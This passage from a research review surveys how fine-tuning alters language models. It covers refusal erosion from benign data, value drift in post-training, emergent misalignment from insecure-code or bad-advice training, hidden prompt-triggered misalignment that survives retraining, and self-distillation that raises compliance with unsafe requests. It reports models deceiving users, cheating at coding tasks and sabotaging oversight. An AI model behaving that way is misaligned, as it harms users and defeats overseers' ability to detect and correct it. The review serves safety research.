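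*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports a similar result for models that process sound. Fine-tuning suppressed their refusals, but the models could still detect harmful content.

Training for flatter minima gave only limited protection. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with a version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) that adjusts for the size of the weights. After 100 examples, this lowered the rate of harmful replies from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, nearly all the benefit was gone, with rates of 68.5% in Llama and 60.3% in Qwen.

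### Telling the explanations apart

The two accounts could both be true, because Springer and colleagues describe how the weights move and Guo and colleagues describe what that movement breaks. The sensitive directions might lie mostly in the weights that connect harmful content to refusals.

But their more specific claims are testable. If the path has to bend before it does harm, moving the weights the same distance straight along the initial gradient should be much safer than following the usual training path. If both do equal harm, the bend is not the main cause. Saving a copy of the model after every update would also show whether displacement along the sensitive directions grows in proportion to t from the start, or as t².

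A more informative test of the routing account would restore the original weights in the late layers and keep the other fine-tuned weights. If refusals returned, the damage would probably be in those layers. Guo and colleagues instead replaced activations, which also carry the effects of all the earlier layers. It would also help to know whether the final layer sharpens before refusals weaken, as it should if it is the cause, or only afterward.

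### When post-training sets a model's values

A model can keep refusing dangerous requests while the views it expresses on contested questions change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked these views through post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to express support, neutrality or opposition. They took the average of these probabilities as the model's expressed value on a topic.

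The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, changed these values quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it political views.

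The next stage, preference training, rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data changed values little. Most pairs of preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in stance, so the data provided little training signal to change the model's values. In their results, however, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, not much less than the largest shift from supervised training.

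Preference training had much larger effects when the two answers took opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues wrote such pairs for 9,453 prompts and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. When the preferred answers were supportive, the probability of support on immigration rose by 0.53. When they were opposed, the model moved only partway toward opposition. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) left values almost unchanged on the same data, probably because it penalizes departures from the model's earlier behavior. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

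Supervised fine-tuning also seems to account for most safety behavior in Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. The released and fine-tuned-only versions scored about the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming tasks. The paper does not extend the finding to other model families.

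As with quantization, an overall rate can hide changes in individual answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from pre-training to release and measured how often each gave up its judgment when a user disagreed. The overall rate typically changed by 0.11, in either direction. But which questions a base model gave in on barely predicted which ones the released model would, with a median similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In OLMo 3, checkpoints from a sibling training route never exceeded 0.23 similarity to the released model, while those from its own route passed 0.9. Different post-training can therefore give models from the same ancestor different weaknesses.

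A model keeps some of what it learned before post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models, which score answers during preference training. The reward models' values differed depending on which language model each was built from. In further experiments, these differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

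These studies mostly concern how values first form. Bhatia and colleagues began supervised training with base models, so their results do not show how much the same data would change a finished chat model. Their DPO experiment is closer to that case because it started from models that had already learned a stance from supervised training. That stance made opposing training less effective but did not prevent a large change.

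## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but the model still does harm only when it receives a harmful request. Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model give harmful answers even to harmless questions, including questions on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have reproduced it many times, but they disagree about its cause, how common it is and how much of the measured effect is real.

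### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash and called for humanity to be eradicated, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). *Nature* published a version of Betley's study in January 2026.

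The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a longer list of 48. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the researchers picked the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behavior, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The 6% figure is therefore a better guide to how broadly the model had changed.

Two control experiments tested which feature of the data caused the broad misalignment. In the first, the replies to the same requests contained secure code. In the second, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was evidently not enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment came from the malicious intent implied by giving users insecure code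 they hadn't asked for.

The teaching control now looks less convincing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, mentioning class materials and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the teaching data had very little effect, with a misalignment rate of 0.3%. So in at least one model, including an innocent explanation in the training data limited the misalignment to certain prompts but didn't prevent it.

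### How small a change is enough

Models can also become broadly misaligned through training that doesn't involve insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, although the training signal was only a score.

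The change to the weights can be very small. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. A rank-1 change is the product of two lists of numbers, one for the rows of the matrix and one for the columns. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, 10,240 numbers determine the changes to all 26 million weights. In a model with 14 billion weights, that is less than one trained number per million weights. Turner and colleagues also found that models of this size could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent.

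Other models hardly change when trained on the original dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters on secure and insecure code for 12 open models, with two random seeds each. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

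| Model | Weights | First run | Second run | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | both runs |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | both runs |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | one run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base model | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | one run |
| Qwen3 30B base model | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | one run |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | | | no consistent effect |

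The same training data can therefore be close to neutral for one model and severe for another, and chance differences between training runs also affect the outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein found that susceptibility increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for bad medical advice. This is hard to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' results for half-billion-weight models, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size in eight models. Size may matter more for some datasets and training settings than for others.

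Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They saved copies of the model during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. In one DeepSeek run, that copy came after 8 of 40 steps.

A late onset could partly be a threshold effect, like the apparent basins under random noise, where the preference for harmful answers grows well before it shows in the replies. Two results offer some support for this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose steadily as training loss fell. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into a good dataset, an internal feature linked to misalignment became more active at 5% bad data, while the measured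 rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

### The persona account

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during pre-training, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning only makes it more likely to imitate the malicious ones. This is an efficient way to predict bad advice about cars, but it also leads the model to give bad answers on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in GPT-4o's case. They picked out the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and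 weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

In the same study, a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when fine-tuned on the same bad advice. This result weakens the simpler explanation that bad data merely erases safety training.

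A feature found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning might be a product of the fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore extracted the persona from Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning. The model processed the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the replies were identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from the descriptions. The directions found this way in four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

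Nadaf then tested whether these directions were needed for emergent misalignment and whether they were enough to cause it:

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with persona directions removed from internal activity during training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning of selected matrices only | 26.7% |
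| The same, with persona directions removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added to internal activity | up to 45.4% |

The fifth row is the most instructive for studying mutations. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions did nothing to prevent the misalignment, although removing the same directions from the activity prevented it completely. A layer's weights can change in some other direction, and the rest of the network can presumably turn that change into persona activity. In the fine-tuned models that Nadaf examined, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona directions, so comparing the weights with a known bad direction would have revealed almost none of the damage.

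Removing the persona directions prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad adviser, which would prevent broad misalignment but not explain it. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. All these experiments used a single model.

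In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice and ranked the heads by how far each pushed the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had little effect on the financial and sports models but lowered the medical model's rate to 33.5%. The final test used only nine prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

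### The generalization account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no special persona is needed to explain emergent misalignment. Any fine-tuning affects prompts similar to the training data more than dissimilar ones, and they claim that emergent misalignment follows the same rule.

To test this, they recorded the original model's internal activity on the training prompts and averaged it to get a center. They then measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users lay from that center, fine-tuned the model, and had a language model score how harmful its replies to those prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful replies. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

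That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the reply to any single prompt. Li and colleagues report the result from the best layer, and they plot averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. How open-ended a prompt is may also explain part of the pattern. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts lay closer to the center, and they leave more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation does. But openness cannot explain the whole pattern, because it was not strongly related to distance for insecure code.

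The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions that returned the same bad recommendations. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The result suggests that the model doesn't simply learn that its author is malicious, since the same bad advice should then have had nearly the same effect in either format.

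In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built training sets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in finance was more likely to tutor badly in medicine than to write harmful critiques.

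Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial language where every question had two valid, harmless answers. They trained a small model to give the first kind of answer on every task, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind on one task, and it began giving the second kind on other tasks too. Broad change from narrow training therefore doesn't require anything like an evil character. But the model had learned a consistent distinction between the two kinds of answer, and fine-tuning may have flipped a general switch between them, which is roughly what the persona account proposes.

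### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because a persona could be a real structure inside the model and still become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The two accounts conflict most clearly over whether every kind of bad data activates the same structure.

Fine-tuning shifted the internal activity of the three advice-trained models in Nadaf's study in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between medical and financial models (0.77 in Olmo 3.1 32B), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). They then tried to repair the medical model by removing a misalignment direction from its activity. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction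 instead raised them to 15.3%.

This is good evidence against a single misalignment direction that works for every dataset. Most evidence for a shared structure comes from advice datasets that Turner and colleagues built in the same way, so the shared format may explain some of the similarity. Nadaf did find that the persona directions for code overlapped with those for the other subjects, but measured this in a model not yet fine-tuned on any of them.

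Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with original models instructed to act evil. The instructed models gave harmful replies whether or not a prompt resembled the insecure-code data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the reply averaged −0.08 for these models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore does not simply put a model in a permanent evil role, but the results are consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training makes the role more likely in some contexts than others.

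Neither account explains why models fail to learn the narrow behavior alone. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping to produce a model that gave bad financial advice but behaved well elsewhere. None produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equal or lower training loss. Narrow solutions may exist, but ordinary training does not seem to reach them easily.

### Doubts about the measurements

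Most studies use a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Vansh Gupta and colleagues in which using different judges or cutoffs on the same answers substantially changed the misalignment rate. Judges' scores also agree only moderately with people's, with a correlation of about 0.6 in Li and colleagues' check of 200 replies.

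Comparisons within one study are more reliable than the misalignment rates it reports. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the alignment cutoff between 20 and 40 for 509,453 scored answers. At every cutoff, more than 96% of 75 models were less misaligned after a second stage of training. Rates of 20% and 6% from different studies may not be comparable, but a large difference between two models scored by the same judge is harder to dismiss.

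Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on good and bad financial advice. The good advice seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples and make the model immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice made the model misaligned again. Because the confound was in the data used to remove the misalignment, it undermines the claim of immunity but not the original finding that bad advice causes misalignment.

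Rao and colleagues also sent their models openly harmful requests from a standard jailbreak test and saw no strong effect. Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are therefore at least partly separate. A model can give harmful answers to innocent questions without becoming much more likely to help with crimes, so a developer who tests only refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

A third doubt is whether bad training data makes models malicious or just less capable. A model that has lost knowledge will give false answers, and a judge may mistake these for deception.

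### A benchmark with matched controls

Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to deal with several of these problems. It uses 3,202 test items to test eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, and it measures general ability and coherence alongside misalignment. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers.

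If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 50% to 75% gives Δ = 0.5, as does a rise from 0% to 50%. The table shows averages over the 13 harmful datasets.

| Model | Average Δ, all behaviors | Δ for deception | Δ for dangerous content | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
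|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
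| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The models trained on good answers had an average Δ near zero, which is the best evidence so far that the harmful content of the answers causes the effect, rather than further training itself. Lost ability cannot explain most of the effect either, since six of the eight models changed by less than 2 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. It could explain part of the result for Ministral, which had both the largest shift and the largest loss of ability.

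The fall in coherence is a bigger worry because the benchmark ignores incoherent answers. For models such as Qwen3 8B, this leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of replies to compare after fine-tuning. The deception figures also make the change look larger than it is. Before fine-tuning, the models already counted as deceptive on 46 to 70% of those items, so Gemma 4's Δ of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of no more than about 23 percentage points.

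Qwen3.8 27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect this is due to its design, which meant the adapters reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. If they are right, the model is robust to this method of fine-tuning, not to bad data in general. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs often gave different results.

The researchers also tested the same models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which track the overall size of a change in behavior fairly well but not its kind. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. When two models had the same rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions, the largest difference between them on any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when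 the researchers tested the same model on different samples of items.

### Undoing the change

On the usual tests, emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that training on good data from almost any subject and task brought the rate close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

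The reversal can be incomplete in ways these tests do not detect. Wang and colleagues' copy was more likely to write insecure code after retraining on health advice than after retraining on secure code. The narrow behavior outlasted the broad misalignment, as it did when researchers merged misaligned adapters with benign ones.

Broad misalignment can also persist after further training and appear mainly when a prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The second round of training clearly removed most of the misalignment, and the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is low but about ten times the rate without that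 format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of those that asked for a Python string. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely but gave some harmful answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

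These results complicate reports that dilution works. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed chat data into six fine-tuning runs on bad advice, and only one model became significantly misaligned, at 18%. The other five may be safe, or may show misalignment only when a prompt looks more like their training data.

Editing the weights afterwards has not worked so far. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from the matrices that write to the model's internal activity. The edited model became misaligned again at the same dose of added persona activity as the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal reappeared in the directions the edit had cleared. All three edits in that study used similar directions, so a better choice of directions might still work.

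### A directed mutation with a hidden phenotype

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice can reliably give a model a new persona while leaving most of its skills intact. Gröger and colleagues' search showed that random weight noise almost never produces a new persona.

To compare fine-tuning with random changes, Nadaf calculated the direction in weight space that would most increase the model's preference for harmful over harmless answers to a set of unrelated questions. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019 with that direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For a random step, the figure was 0.0000029, about 6,600 times smaller, which fits the earlier calculation for random steps.

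A first step on ordinary conversation scored 0.023, slightly higher than a first step on insecure code, even though training on ordinary conversation does not make models broadly misaligned. The similarity therefore shows that real training data of any kind, not just bad data, moves the weights toward changes in behavior. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code in its teaching version, but only by about 7%.

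The weight directions that misaligned models had moved along were also unusually sharp, with 6.9 times the total curvature of a matched set of random directions. That curvature was concentrated in fewer directions. This could mean that character is one of the traits that tolerate little change to the weights. But the same could be true of any direction that fine-tuning uses, and Nadaf did not test this with a harmless fine-tune.

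Conditional misalignment resembles what biologists call cryptic genetic variation, in which mutations have no visible effect until the environment changes. A model that passes the standard questions after retraining may carry a similar hidden change. Developers who build on that model would inherit the change without knowing which prompts reveal it.

### Harmful answers and harmful goals

Most of these experiments score single replies, so they don't test whether a model that says it would like to rule the world would work toward that goal if it had the chance. Some replies are closer to parody. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment respond to sarcasm and satire, and models trained on obviously bad advice more often gave absurd answers.

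The replies also vary more than one would expect if a settled goal guided the model's behavior. In Nadaf's experiment, the misaligned model gave harmful answers in nearly half of its attempts at some questions and in none of its attempts at others. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changed its meaning. The average harm score still varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions of the same question, depending on the model.

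Good answers also don't prove that a model has good goals. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main set of questions, but it deceived users more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Long tasks in which the model can act, repeated with different wording, tools and obstacles, would give better evidence about its goals. If it kept working toward the same harmful outcome by whatever means were available, a goal would be a more natural explanation than a habit of giving bad answers.

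## Goal drift over many generations of imperfect copies

A model's goals could change over a long series of inexact copies even if each copy differed little from the one before. Goals are hard to measure in a single model and harder to track across a lineage, so most of the evidence concerns simpler traits. A short calculation shows which kinds of copying error matter most.

### How errors add up

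Suppose that each copy adds an independent random error to every weight, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so after k copies the total error has a variance of kσ² and a standard deviation of σ√k. If each copy instead moves a weight by σ in the same direction every time, nothing cancels out and the total is σk. These are the totals for σ = 0.001:

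| Number of copies | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (σ√k) | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Consistent errors (σk) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 1 |

The total error reaches 0.01 after 100 copies if the errors are random, but after only 10 if they are consistent. In the noise experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B lost about half its programming score at 0.005, a level that random errors would reach after 25 copies.

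This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that each copy comes from the one before, that errors are the same size in every generation and do not depend on the current weights, and that nobody discards or repairs bad copies.

Real copying errors probably have both a random and a consistent part. If the consistent part is a tenth the size of the random part, the random part dominates for the first 100 copies, and the consistent part does after that. A bias too small to notice in any one copy can therefore determine where a long lineage ends up.

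Random errors are also very unlikely to carry a working model to a particular new goal. Random copying with σ = 0.001 typically moves a model by only 0.001√k along any one direction in weight space after k generations. One ordinary fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5 7B by 3.14, and random copying would need about ten million generations to move it that far in the same direction. By then, the noise on each weight would be many times larger than the weights, so the model would have stopped working long before.

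The calculation does not apply to repeated rounding, because the errors are not independent. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight already rounded to 0.2 stays there however often the software rounds it again. Rounding on the same grid can also erase or enlarge a small change from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.23, the next rounding returns it to 0.2, but if it moves the weight to 0.26, rounding takes it to 0.3. Switching to another format creates new errors, because the allowed values are different.

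### Lineages of models trained on their own output

In most experiments on real lineages, each generation inherits traits by training on text the previous one wrote. Errors come from randomness in that text and from imperfect learning.

These lineages tend to get worse at predicting text written by people. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared them with lineages that trained on real text for the same number of generations. By the fifth generation, their perplexity was 2.13 times that of the comparison lineage for Pythia 160M and 1.46 times for Gemma 2 2B.

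Using fresh random numbers in each generation, *Break Step* (2026) found that five of eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent. After three generations, the five models' perplexity was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. Reusing the same random numbers added a faster change in particular phrases, as expected if repeated errors add up and independent ones partly cancel. In one model, the drift was about the same whether each generation started from its parent's weights or from the original weights, so the text alone was enough to pass on the drift.

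Personality traits were more stable. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. In most experiments, each generation started from the original weights and trained on its predecessor's answers or documents. A language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later as amplification.

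Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In the experiments with documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. With enough training data, a trait could last for at least 20 generations without becoming stronger. Small differences in the data sometimes changed the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth generation in runs that began with 26. Amplified traits usually came with a loss of coherence, and one lineage ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

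The results changed when each generation started from its parent's weights and was trained with DPO, a type of preference training, to favor answers from the latest model over answers from the original. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme level. They mostly stopped growing when each generation started from the original weights instead. This matches the calculation, since the training pushed in the same direction every time and each generation inherited the earlier changes. The experimenters had therefore built the push into the training.

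Models can drift in a consistent direction without anyone intending it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to imitate themselves. The model predicts each word of an answer with an extra cue in its prompt, then learns to make the same predictions without the cue. After each update, the new model becomes the teacher, so one training run contains a long lineage of slightly different models.

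The experiment used 20 harmful prompts that the original models had refused or answered safely. With the word "Excellent" as the cue, compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. A cue about liking owls also had a large effect, while a cue asking the model not to help did not reduce safety. The models' ability to do mathematics and follow instructions remained intact. Even feedback from a simulated user who accepted and praised refusals raised Qwen's compliance to as much as 64%.

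The percentages come from the point in training with the highest combined score on two tests of harmfulness, so they show how far the drift can go, not where a typical run would end. Harmless prompts caused the effect when the researchers selected them for their gradients, but not when they were randomly generated.

### Selection for robustness

The calculation left out selection, which makes some copies more likely than others to leave descendants. In a large population, selection can favor genotypes that tolerate mutation, even when all the surviving genotypes are equally fit.

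In 1999, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen explained why in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. Suppose three equally fit genotypes form a chain, A–B–C, and every mutation off the chain is lethal. B has two neutral neighbors, while A and C have one each. If the population were spread evenly, its members would average 1.33 neutral neighbors. But mutated offspring of B survive more often, so B's share grows from 33% to 41%, and the average rises to √2, or 1.41. In general, this average settles at the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which genotypes are neighbors.

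Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated 18-letter RNA molecules, using a neutral network of 51,028 sequences that fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 one-letter mutants, and an average of 12.0 of these are neutral. Evolving populations moved to a part of the network where the average was about 15.7, which raised their mutational robustness (the fraction of mutants that are neutral) from 0.22 to 0.29, or by 31%.

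This increase in robustness requires many mutants to compete at once. It was strongest when the population size multiplied by the mutation rate exceeded about 500, and it disappeared when the product was below 1. A lineage with only one model per generation is always at the low end of this range, so it drifts along the neutral network without becoming more robust than the network's average.

### Survival of the flattest

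Selection can even favor robustness over speed. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, write a type's growth as its rate of copying multiplied by the share of its copies that work. The table compares a fast, fragile type with a slow, robust one:

| Type | Copies per generation | Working copies when errors are common | Growth | Working copies when errors are rare | Growth |
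|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and fragile | 2.0 | 40% | 0.80 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Slow and robust | 1.2 | 90% | 1.08 | 98% | 1.18 |

The fast type easily outcompetes the robust type when errors are rare, but when errors are common, the fast type shrinks by 20% per generation while the robust type grows by 8%. Biologists call this survival of the flattest because the robust type sits on a lower but flatter fitness peak.

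Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones*, give a formula that includes mutational robustness R directly:

growth = f(1 − U(1 − R)),

where f is the rate of copying and U is the share of copies that carry a mutation. If one type copies 10% faster but has an R of 0.3, and its rival has an R of 0.7, the rival wins once more than about 21% of copies carry a mutation.

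*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the prediction with small computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times higher in one member of each pair. In 12 pairs, the program that prevailed in the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two programs in each of these pairs compete directly, the faster one always won at low mutation rates and lost at high ones. According to Wilke and Adami, the faster program in two pairs had been more than ten times as fast. They also noted that virologists had not yet found clear evidence of the effect in viruses.

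The same thing can happen with traits that vary continuously, as weights do. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) proves that a population on a very high but steep fitness peak can die out if mutations are large enough.

The error threshold is the mutation rate above which a population can no longer stay near its fittest genotype. If the fittest genotype copies itself twice as fast as its mutants, at least half of its copies must be exact, or mutants will appear faster than selection can remove them. For a genome with 1,000 positions, this allows an error rate of up to about 0.07% per position. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* distinguishes this threshold from the mutation rate at which a population moves off a high fitness peak but can still stay on a flatter one. When a model's files are copied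 exactly, its mutation rate is far below both thresholds.

### Neural networks that copy themselves

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) observed selection among small networks that copy themselves. They evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to classify handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that described its design. Both the mutation rate and the distribution of mutations' effects evolved. However, offspring inherited only the design and had to learn their weights from scratch, so the experiment provides little evidence about inherited weights.

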